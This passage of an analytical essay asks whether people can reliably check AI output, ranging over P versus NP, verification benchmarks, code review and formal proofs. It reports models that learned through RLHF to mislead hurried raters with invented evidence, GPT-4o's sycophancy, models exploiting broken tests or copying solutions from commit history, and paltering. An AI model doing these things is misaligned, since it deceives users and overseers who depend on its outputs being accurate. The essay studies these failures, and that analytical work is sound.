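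Checks like these remove the problem with selecting for approval. An AI could submit a billion pairs of factors, each with a persuasive explanation, and only the correct pairs would pass. Selecting harder for approval does no damage here because approval and quality coincide. The 2021 reply depends on how many of the problems people care about resemble factoring in this way.

### P, NP and certificates

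Computer scientists define the difference between finding and checking precisely, using decision problems. A decision problem is a yes-or-no question about any input of a given kind, such as whether a partly filled sudoku grid has a solution. (The grid can be any size, since a computer could in principle store the answers for every grid of one fixed size.) A decision problem belongs to the class P if some algorithm answers it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length n, such as n³. Trying every possibility usually takes exponential time, such as 2^n steps. When n is 100, n³ is a million and 2^n is about 10^30.

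A problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. For sudoku, the completed grid is a certificate. More exactly, there must be a polynomial-time checking algorithm V and a polynomial p such that, for every input x:

the answer is "yes" exactly when V(x, c) accepts some certificate c of length at most p(|x|)

Here |x| is the length of x. The word "exactly" matters for judging AI because it means that if the true answer is "no", V rejects every certificate, however cleverly designed.

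The definition doesn't require certificates for "no" answers. A completed grid proves that a sudoku has a solution, but there may be no comparably short proof that another sudoku has none. Problems whose "no" answers have short certificates form a class called co-NP. One commenter on Wentworth's later work thought that some safety questions look more like co-NP than NP. For example, if the question is whether a plan is free of dangerous hidden messages, someone who finds one can prove the answer is "no" by showing it, but reading a clean plan doesn't prove that it contains none.

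Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, describes the P versus NP problem as the question of whether every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time can also be solved in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe the answer is no, meaning that P differs from NP, but nobody has proved this. Wentworth agrees with them, but he gives a 10–15% chance that P equals NP, which he guesses is higher than most of his readers would give.

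*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022) points out that NP consists of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the P ≠ NP conjecture implies only that some of these problems are hard to solve. Using it to show that checking is generally easy assumes the conclusion. The conjecture also concerns how the work grows in the worst cases as inputs get larger, so it has no direct bearing on whether a particular reviewer can check a particular design.

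A commenter under the post thought the conjecture deserved a little more credit. For any fixed decision problem, checking can't be harder than solving if people may choose how to check, because a checker can always ignore the certificate and solve the problem from scratch. That point is trivial, but a more substantial one is that some problems, and arguably many, are feasible to check but not to solve. This is a good reason to expect easy checking to be common among well-defined problems, but someone still has to show that a given problem is easy to check.

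### Programs that halt

Wentworth's post also gives an example where finding a solution is easier than checking one. It is easy to write a program that halts (eventually stops running), such as one that prints a word and ends. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can correctly tell, for every program, whether it halts.

Several commenters complained that this compares two different things. The writer has to produce only one program, which they can choose, while the checker has to handle every possible program. It is easy to confirm that the one-word program halts. One commenter preferred the example of semiprimes, numbers that are the product of exactly two primes. Making a large semiprime is easy, but someone who receives only the product seems to have to factor it to confirm that it is a semiprime. Both tasks are possible here, and the checker has much more work than the maker.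 But the difficulty of checking can depend on what the maker provides. If the maker sends the two primes along with the number, checking is easy too, because computers can quickly test whether a number is prime.

Christiano replied to Wentworth that the intuition that checking is easier than finding comes mostly from ordinary experience and little from complexity theory. People find it easier to review papers than to write them, they often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort the fraud took, and they can tell that a program is useful to them without being able to write it. He accepted that in many cases checking is no easier than finding, but doubted that those cases matter much for delegating work.

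He illustrated this with a pile of sand. Someone who wants a pile more than 6 inches tall may receive one that is 6.0000001 inches tall. Deciding whether it qualifies would take very precise instruments and a careful definition of "tall", but the customer can just ask for a taller pile. Similarly, someone who asks for a program that halts may receive one that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and stops if it finds one. They don't have to work out whether it ever stops, because they can ask for a different program.

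This makes the judge's job much easier, because the judge only has to avoid accepting bad proposals, not classify every possible proposal correctly. The judge can reject anything unclear, though this can mean losing some good proposals. That loss doesn't matter for piles of sand or halting programs, since clear examples are plentiful. It could matter a lot for a task where an AI is better than its judges because it does things they don't understand. If every working design for some machine depends on physics that the judges can't follow, they will reject them all.

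### Cases that seem clear and are not

Wentworth answered that borderline cases aren't the main danger. He thought checking is likely to be hard when there is an adversary, even an implicit one, because the check then has to work on every input the adversary might choose. An adversary would look for something that fools both the check and the person relying on it, rather than a pile that is barely tall enough, so the person would never think of sending it back.

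He didn't accept the everyday examples either. Reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. If missing one meant a death sentence, he expected almost nobody would consider themselves competent to review. People likewise don't expect to catch all fraud, or even most of it. He also thought writing secure software was easier than verifying that a given program is secure.

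Christiano pointed out that if *including* an error meant death, nobody would be competent to write papers either. He thought delegation to AI needs only a meaningful chance of catching fraud. He agreed that checking arbitrary code for security is much harder than writing secure code, because an attacker can hide one flaw anywhere and a defender has to check all of the code. But once someone points out a flaw, others can usually confirm it quickly, and he expected people to use AI systems to point flaws out. He asked for an example of a vulnerability that would be hard to confirm even after someone had pointed it out.

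Wentworth replied that not having seen such examples is very weak evidence, because people would mostly fail to notice them even if they were common. He suggested looking at contests for obscure code and at jury trials. He took the unreliability of juries as a sign that ordinary people often can't confirm an error in one lawyer's case when the other lawyer points it out. Another commenter thought juries might go wrong for different reasons, such as not understanding the criteria they are meant to apply, or ignoring them. Christiano had looked at some results of the Underhanded C contest, in which programmers hide misbehaviour in innocent-looking code, and thought laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone explained them. He also proposed ways to test this. Researchers could look for flaws that take an hour to confirm, then ten hours, then a hundred. With software, someone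 who claims to have found a vulnerability can prove it by carrying out the attack.

Christiano has the stronger argument about whether the question is testable, but the exchange doesn't resolve a difficulty that a commenter raised. The user wants to know that the program does exactly what they asked for, which means it has no flaws at all. Confirming and fixing flaws one by one doesn't establish that none are left.

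Sending back unclear work doesn't protect judges from answers they mistakenly think they understand, and training can make such answers more common. If raters reject every answer that looks obscure, RLHF will make the model's answers look clear. Some will look clear because the model has learned to explain itself and others because it has learned to leave out whatever would have raised doubts, and ratings alone don't show which is which.

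Judges can ask for a proof as well as clarity. One commenter argued that the halting example goes wrong because the program's writer gives no support for the claim that it halts. They said the judge should demand a proof with the program, and return both if the proof is too hard to check. Another commenter pointed out that no algorithm can decide in general whether a program computes a given function, but checking a purported proof that it does is mechanical, so the proof serves as a certificate. Demanding a proof also answers Wentworth's point about adversaries, as long as the proof is in a language that lets a computer check every step, because a correct checker rejects every invalid proof, however clever its writer.

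Outside mathematics and programming, "proof" usually means reasoning and citations, and people can misjudge those just as they can misjudge the answer. Even a sound proof may not establish what the judge wanted to know.

### "Easier" and "easy"

Much of this dispute conflates the claim that checking a solution is *easier* than finding one with the claim that checking is *easy*, meaning that judges can do it reliably with the time and knowledge they have. In the comments on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, one commenter accused Wentworth of attacking the claim that checking is easy when the other side had only said that it is easier. Wentworth had written that Christiano thinks checking is generally "easy" in some sense, and had offered his list of disappointing household goods as evidence against that. An alignment researcher in the same discussion said that Christiano doesn't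 believe checking is generally easy either, and regards hiring, for example, as a hard verification problem.

Checking a solution can be much easier than finding one and still be too hard for a human rater. Suppose a team needs a thousand years of work to find a flaw-free design and ten years to check one. Checking is then a hundred times easier, but a rater with an afternoon still can't do it. Raters can also check some solutions that are about as hard to check as to find. For example, checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and anyone with some patience can do it.

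Comparing the difficulty of checking and finding helps in deciding whether to delegate, since there is little point in having an assistant whose work takes more effort to check than to do oneself. But the 2021 reply included a stronger claim, that an AI asked for a superconductor was unlikely to produce an answer that looks good but doesn't work. That claim holds only if judges rarely accept bad proposals, so checking must be easy, or at least reliable with an amount of effort someone is willing to spend. The reply's stated premise, that evaluating is far easier than finding, doesn't establish either condition.

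As AI models improve, they find solutions with less effort, so checking a solution may stop being easier than finding one, even though checking has become no harder. In a field where this happens, judges could still reliably tell good answers from bad.

Wentworth also concludes in the 2024 discussion that people can generally outsource any property they can easily check, since they can reject work that lacks it. Whatever they can't check then becomes the main obstacle to solving the problem. This seems right for properties people need. It also means that success at outsourcing the checkable parts of a task is poor evidence about the rest.

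### Choosing a refrigerator

When a reader asked whether AI would need to solve problems outside NP, Wentworth answered that most real-world problems already are. His example was shopping for the refrigerator that is best by his own long-term values. To put this problem in NP, he would need to write down a fixed circuit of logical operations that some input satisfies if and only if a given refrigerator is the best one for him. He has no idea how to write that circuit. Putting a perfect simulation of himself inside it wouldn't help, because neither his stated values nor his choices are the same as his long-term values. A mathematical proof from an AI wouldn't help either, because he couldn't tell whether its assumptions about his values were correct.

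Another commenter thought "outside NP" was misleading here. Some well-defined problems are probably outside NP, such as counting the ways to make a logical formula true. That problem can be solved by trying every assignment of true and false and counting those that work, though this may take far too long. Nobody can describe even a slow procedure for choosing the refrigerator, because the problem lacks a specification, which more computing power won't supply. If someone could write down a quickly computable score for each refrigerator, the problem would be in P, because a computer could score them all and pick the highest.

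The commenter is right, and this limits how useful P and NP are in the debate. The theory applies after someone has stated exactly what counts as a solution. Wentworth's case against human feedback is largely about the earlier stage, when people don't know what to ask for.

A missing specification isn't always a serious problem. Someone who only needs a refrigerator that fits the kitchen and keeps food cold can write down those requirements and check them. Wentworth set a much harder standard by asking for the best refrigerator.

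In his other examples, checking is hard for a different reason. He knows fairly well what he wants to find out, but he lacks the evidence. He imagines being one of 100 workers on an expensive product that the company can launch only once, and that works only if every worker does their part correctly. The product fails, and he still can't say whether his own part was at fault, because finding out would be a large and costly project. He also imagines reading a paper claiming that a protein called FoxO mediates inflammation during a type of skull surgery. He could look for signs of invented data or statistical fishing, but one paper doesn't contain enough information to show whether its result is basically right.

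Software can have both problems. If a contractor sends Wentworth a large piece of C code, he wants to know that it does what he wanted and has no security holes. Formal verification tools are meant to check both. But he thinks stating what he wants in such a tool's language takes at least as much work as writing the code, and he expects a good security specialist would still distrust the tool's assumptions.

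How easy a piece of work is to check can also depend on what the judge is checking for. A commenter who writes software described being lost when a colleague starts on the next step of their code, because the step is part of a plan in the colleague's head. When the colleague finishes the whole feature, the commenter can usually review it much faster than they could have built it. But approving the code doesn't settle whether it was the right feature to build, which may become apparent only after users have had it for a few months. It is harder still to judge whether the company is going in the right direction, and the commenter would rather make that decision than judge someone else's.

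### What makes a task easy to verify

In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed a rule for which tasks AI will master. His essay, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, claims that how easily AI can learn a task is "proportional" to how easily someone can verify solutions to it. More specifically, he thinks it depends on five conditions:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
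- a check takes no more than a few seconds;
- many solutions can go through the check at the same time;
- the result of the check is closely correlated with the quality of the solution;
- the check can rank solutions to the same problem by how good they are, so that partial progress counts.

Wei's best example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that generates candidate solutions, scores them and builds on the better ones. It can work on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. This problem meets all five conditions because a computer can confirm that the small hexagons fit without overlapping and then measure the large one.

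Wei uses "proportional" loosely, since he doesn't measure either quantity. As evidence, he observes that AI has so far solved most proposed benchmarks, and that nearly all the popular ones meet the first four conditions. But he also says that a benchmark that didn't meet those conditions would struggle to become popular. Results on popular benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of how AI does on tasks that are hard to check.

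The conditions are more demanding than the everyday idea of easy checking, because training needs a great many checks. A very expensive test that takes a month might be adequate for deciding whether one proposal works but useless for training a model.

Wei thinks checking a solution can be as hard as finding one, or harder. He says the two are about equally hard for adding two 900-digit numbers and for some data-processing programs, where following someone else's code takes as long as writing your own. Checking every factual statement in an essay, he says, can take longer than writing the essay. Anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it benefits the general population.

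One of his examples of easy checking is less convincing. He says that a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers many years to build, while any layperson can quickly verify that it works properly. A layperson can verify that photographs load, but not that the site keeps passwords safe or will stay up under heavy traffic, so the example holds only for a very short specification.

Wei also argues that people can make a task easier to check by preparing in advance. With an answer key, checking the final answer to a competition mathematics problem is trivial. With test cases that cover enough situations, a computer can check in moments a program that would be tedious to read. Preparation may help only partly. A list of famous Dutch soccer players makes it easier to check answers to "Name a Dutch soccer player", but a correct answer may not be on the list.

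Preparing a check in advance saves work if many answers go through it. Somebody has to solve a problem, or already know the answer, to write an answer key, so a key is no use for a problem that nobody can solve. But people can often write tests for a program they couldn't write themselves, such as a test that a list comes out in alphabetical order, so test suites can still work when a model is better than its judges. However, tests check only the cases that somebody thought to include, and in effect they become the specification.

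### Automatic checks that fail

The best-known tests of AI programming show how much can go wrong. SWE-bench gives a model a problem from a real software project, then runs tests on the model's code. In August 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a version from which it had tried to remove impossible or badly specified tasks. Developers then used it widely to compare models.

In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it no longer supported the benchmark. *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that OpenAI had examined 138 problems that models often failed, a little over a quarter of the set. At least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. The rate in the whole set is presumably lower, because models are more likely to fail problems with faulty tests.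 OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but soon withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some tasks are too strict, too vague or misleading because they come from real projects. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from a project's commit history, the record of past changes to its code.

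These failures don't matter equally for Wentworth's argument. A test that rejects correct code wastes good work and makes a model look worse than it is, but it doesn't lead anyone to rely on bad code. A test that accepts incorrect code is much more dangerous, because people may then rely on code that doesn't work. Copied code may fix the bug perfectly well, so copying is a failure only for someone who wanted to know whether the model could solve the problem itself.

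METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, faced a related problem in June 2026, when it found that one model's score depended on how METR counted cheating. If a model passes a test by exploiting a flaw in it, an evaluator can record a success, a failure or no result. To choose between these, people have to decide what they meant the test to measure, because running it again doesn't settle which is right.

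Persuasion could not make any of the tests in these benchmarks pass a bad program, which is a large advantage of outcome tests. But people wrote the tests, and they made mistakes that even a careful attempt to clean up the benchmark didn't catch. The same pressure that leads a model to exploit a rater's blind spots can lead it to exploit gaps in a test suite. A faulty test is easier to fix than a rater's faulty judgment, though, because engineers can inspect the test, correct it and run it again on every old answer.

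### Four questions for any field

Wei's conditions are about whether AI can learn a task quickly. Anyone deciding whether to trust the answers that judges approve in a particular field can ask four plainer questions:

1. Is the specification complete? A factoring problem states everything that a solution has to satisfy. Wentworth's request for a cheap fusion generator said nothing about bombs.

2. Is there an outcome test? If there isn't, judges have only their opinion of the proposal. If there is, it matters how much of the specification it covers.

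3. How fast and repeatable is the test? A computer can rerun a program's tests thousands of times a day, so people can find mistakes in the tests and correct them. A diet takes years to test, and a product that a company can launch only once gives a single result, which may not even show which part failed.

4. Can people survive a failed trial? Christiano's customer can always send the sand back, because accepting the wrong pile does no lasting harm. Someone who has published the plans for the generator has no such option.

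## Experiments on people judging AI output unaided

To measure how well people judge AI output without testing the outcome, researchers can give them tasks with known answers, hide the answers and compare their verdicts with the truth. If the judges do badly because they lack knowledge, they need help from someone who has it. If they lack time, they need less material to judge, and if they have no reason to care whether an answer is right, they need a better incentive or a different question.

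### Training on approval, then asking people to check

The best-known experiment of this kind comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Human raters judged answers that two small models, with 7 billion parameters each, gave before and after RLHF. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

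For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One was trained on people's ratings of similar answers and arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare the answers of two models. For the programming task, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the benchmark's two easiest tests.

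Thirty-five hired raters, all native English speakers and mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged answers to questions about a passage. They had the passage in front of them and three minutes per question. Ten computer science and engineering students judged programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write their own tests and run the code. The raters didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

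RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but it changed the raters' verdicts a lot:

| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific ratings | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

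The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. In the worst case, the raters chose the wrong one of two answers 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

The raters' comments help explain this. Before RLHF, a wrong argument was often easy to spot, for example because it began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. Afterwards the arguments were more consistent, and the model's invented evidence was more convincing. Wrong programs had typically failed the first test a rater wrote, but after RLHF some passed every test the raters tried. The programs were also harder to read, so the raters relied more on tests.

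The raters mainly lacked time. They had a financial incentive to be right, and they worked at least as hard after RLHF as before. The readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, while the programmers spent slightly longer on each program after RLHF (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The reading wasn't too hard for them either, since the "correct" answers came from groups of three to five people who read the passages without a time limit.

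Raters could run the code in the programming task, so it isn't quite a case of human feedback alone. But the training had favoured programs that pass simple tests like the raters' own.

### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll planned to build on this experiment but found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. During training, the model was given only the first few hundred words of each passage. They had GPT-4o check these excerpts, and in about 86–88% of cases the excerpt didn't contain enough information to answer the question, so the model usually had no way to find the right answer. The reward model was given the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the passage, so it had no way to recognise the right answer. When they reran the training, the model picked the same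 letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then repaired the version trained on Chatbot Arena votes by switching to a newer model that could take in the whole passage, having it reason before answering, and giving the passage to the reward model as well. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they kept the newer model but went back to the shortened passages, accuracy remained close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

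Chandna and colleagues repaired only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the part with human raters, so we don't know whether the repaired model's remaining wrong answers would also have fooled people more often than before. They found milder problems in the programming task, where the code cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the model's programs. The limit may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read, but they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the effect in that task.

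Wen and colleagues defended their design in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They said they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because people with limited time can't check a long article for every answer. They added that cutting long inputs short is common outside the richest AI companies. One reader answered that the original paper had presented its training as standard practice, and that many later papers had cited it as a natural example.

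The critics are right that the experiment doesn't show what RLHF normally does. Withholding the passage from the reward model is a reasonable way to simulate a rater who has no time to read it. But the model being trained didn't get the passage either, so it had less information than its judges, which makes it a poor stand-in for a narrowly superhuman AI. In the repaired run, the model could find the right answer, and training on an imperfect reward made it much more accurate.

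The results on human judgement hold up better. Despite the problems in training, the raters had the full passage and still accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers that came with a consistent argument. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides some related evidence. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the evaluators' top rating, an increase of 48%. On a benchmark about marketplace products, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true. The benchmark measures how often the model used such language, not how often people believed a wrong answer, so this isn't a replication.

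### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Training on users' approval also went wrong in a widely used product. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. Its replies flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that users' feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI reports no experiment that separates the effect of the button feedback from that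 of the other changes.

Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests that could have delayed the release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval.

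By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that GPT-4o wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

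Giving users more time or higher pay wouldn't have solved this, because people who click a thumbs-up are reporting that they liked an answer and have little motive to consider whether it was good for them. They also can't yet know how the advice will turn out. OpenAI needed to ask users a different question, or to ask later. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let its testers' doubts block a release even when the metrics look good.

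The episode supports Wentworth's argument that optimising for approval can make a model worse while its ratings look fine. But people's opinions also exposed the problem, since the expert testers noticed something before the release, and OpenAI reversed the update within days after looking at early use, including users' feedback. Flattery is fairly easy to spot for anyone looking for it. A hidden danger in a fusion generator would be much harder to find, so the quick recovery isn't much reassurance about such cases.

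### AI against expert persuaders

An AI's persuasiveness matters if judges mostly see its arguments. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a stance on UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI persuader without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

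The AI models shifted attitudes more than every group of human persuaders did:

- by 8.2 points more than ordinary online workers;
- by 5.6 points more than the top performers in a persuasion tournament among 1,154 such workers;
- by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm;
- by 4.6 points more than 56 elite debaters, including four world champions.

The debaters had chosen the issues themselves, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about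 7.

Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It averaged 294 words per message with almost no delay, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

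When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

Persuading someone about policy differs from getting a rater to approve a bad proposal. The participants had no correct answer to find, and nobody paid them for finding flaws. They heard only one side, from an AI instructed to persuade them. Of those who initially opposed the stance, 52% still did not support it after talking to the AI. A physicist whose job is to reject bad superconductor recipes would presumably be harder to persuade, though the experiments didn't test that.

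The difficulty of checking many claims at once probably does carry over. These participants lacked the knowledge to recognise false claims and the time to look up dozens of claims, and they had little reason to try. Limiting the length of an AI's answers would reduce the time needed to check them, but it wouldn't make them more accurate. Even the AI that wrote short messages was as persuasive as the best human group.

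### Code review when submissions double

Before a professional programmer's changes go into a product, a colleague routinely reads them and either approves them or asks for improvements. Each submitted set of changes is called a pull request. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened to this process at a medium-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double productivity within twelve months, measured by merged (accepted) pull requests per engineer. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

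The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, AI was writing about 90% of them, according to the company's own labels. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

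The reviewers couldn't keep up. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without commenting. The share of pull requests reviewed automatically by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

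He and colleagues found no sign that much more bad code got through. The share of pull requests that were reverts, meaning changes that undo an earlier change, fell slightly. In the one or two weeks after merging an AI-written pull request, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the company's code. These results count against the pessimists, because cutting careful human reading by almost half should have caused visible trouble if that reading had been the main thing keeping bad code out.

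But programmers revert a change only after noticing a problem, so an undiscovered security hole, or code that will be hard to maintain in three years, doesn't raise the revert rate. The researchers say that their measures miss defects, outages and maintainability, and that the rapid growth in pull requests dilutes the share of reverts. The company also had other safeguards, including the AI reviewers, and people could see whether the software worked once it was in use. The study is therefore good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but much weaker evidence about hidden flaws, which are Wentworth's main concern.

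The reviewers lacked time more than knowledge or willingness. He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, and found that AI-written ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge once a human had started reviewing them. The reviewers who did engage with AI code evidently didn't approve it without scrutiny. Similarly, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

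Other organisations show a similar loss of attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Humans steadily reviewed about 80% of pull requests written without AI, but the rate for those written with AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for pull requests that used AI, and to 46% for the rest. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a human with AI were closed without any explicit review.

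### Hurried raters and real experts

An obvious objection to these experiments is that the raters were hurried and poorly paid, whereas an expert judging an important proposal would have weeks to decide, colleagues to consult and a reputation to protect.

The complaint about pay is weak for Wen and colleagues, who paid readers $3 for each correct verdict and $1.50 for each wrong one. At three minutes per question, a reader would earn $60 an hour if always right and $30 if always wrong. The programmers earned $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one. The complaint fits Hackenburg and colleagues' participants better, who earned about £12 an hour and had no correct verdict to aim for.

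The complaint about time is much stronger. Three minutes isn't enough to read a passage of several thousand words properly, and people with no time limit supplied the answer key. Wen and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't compare raters of different ability. Their results don't show how often a patient specialist would accept the same wrong answers.

However, people also judge AI output hurriedly outside experiments. The engineers in He and colleagues' study were professionals who knew their company's software, and they too gave each submission less attention as the volume grew. Training a model also takes a great many ratings, which makes long expert reviews expensive. Wen and colleagues point out that companies train and evaluate models partly on votes from anonymous users who may spend about a minute on each comparison. Hurried raters are therefore often more realistic for training.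 An expert with weeks to spare is more realistic when an organisation is deciding whether to adopt a single proposal, such as a new drug or a reactor design. But even a good expert then sees only what the trained model produces, and hurried ratings may already have trained the model to make its mistakes hard to spot.

In none of these experiments did experts judge an AI that knew more than they did. Without an answer key from someone better informed, researchers would have to record the experts' verdicts and wait to see whether they were right. OpenAI got its answer about GPT-4o in a few days, but many questions would take years to settle.

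## Mathematics: proofs, formal checks and the right statement

Mathematics should be the best case for the 2021 reply, which named it first among the fields where a solution that looks right to people usually is right. But checking a proof can mean finding out whether the argument is valid, whether it proves the intended statement, or why the result is true. A mathematician who carefully reads a colleague's proof usually learns all three. AI systems now produce results for which people have good evidence on one of these questions and very little on the others.

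A counterexample is the easiest thing to check. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that a fifth power can't be the sum of four smaller fifth powers. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found this:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Lander and Parkin disproved a conjecture of Euler's with one equation, 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. Both sides equal 61,917,364,224, so anyone with a calculator can confirm that Euler was wrong, without knowing how Lander and Parkin found the numbers or whether they argued well for them. A numerical answer is just as easy to check if you can substitute it into the original equation. It's harder if the problem is to find the largest number with some property, because somebody then has to prove that no larger number has it.

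### What Lean checks and what it leaves to people

A formal proof is almost as easy to check, at least for someone who only wants to know whether it is valid. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can verify every step. The work goes roughly like this:

1. Someone defines the objects involved, such as "smooth function" or "solution", usually by building on a shared library.
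2. Someone states the theorem using those definitions.
3. Someone writes a proof in which every step has to follow from axioms, definitions or earlier theorems.
4. Lean's core program, the kernel, goes through the proof and rejects it if any step fails.
5. A reviewer confirms that the author added no axioms and left no "sorry", the keyword that marks a gap to fill in later.

An AI can do the first three steps. If the proof passes the last two, the theorem follows from the axioms, barring a bug in the kernel. It doesn't matter how long or persuasive the proof is.

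Until recently, writing formal proofs was too much work for most research. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026), John D. Cook describes it as having been excruciatingly tedious, and notes that several recent AI results in mathematics came with Lean proofs from the start.

Lean doesn't check whether the definitions and the theorem mean what people think they mean. For example, Lean's natural numbers include 0, and their subtraction stops at 0, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who forgets this can prove a theorem about n − 1 that isn't quite the theorem they wanted.

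Other traps are much larger. Reservoir's *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* describes a public attempt to state seven problems, each with a million-dollar prize, in Lean. One concerns Yang–Mills theory, the equations that physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces. The problem is to prove that the theory exists as rigorous mathematics in four dimensions and has a "mass gap", meaning that it predicts no massless particles. The project's maintainers warn that their formal version doesn't tie its objects to Yang–Mills theory or to relativity, so a two-dimensional toy model could satisfy the existence part. Until September 2026, the formal version also contained a contradictory condition that no theory could meet. When no theory fits a definition, Lean would accept both a proof that every such theory has a mass gap and a proof that every such theory lacks one.

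Someone can make this mistake in good faith. In July 2025 a self-described outsider to academia asked Lean users for feedback on a proof of Yang–Mills existence and the mass gap (Washburn, 2025, *New Member*). He wrote that the proof had 9,250 lines, no gaps and no added axioms, and that it relied on his own framework. The final theorem has the right name, but people have to judge whether its definitions describe the theory that physicists use. Physicists still regard the mass gap as unsolved.

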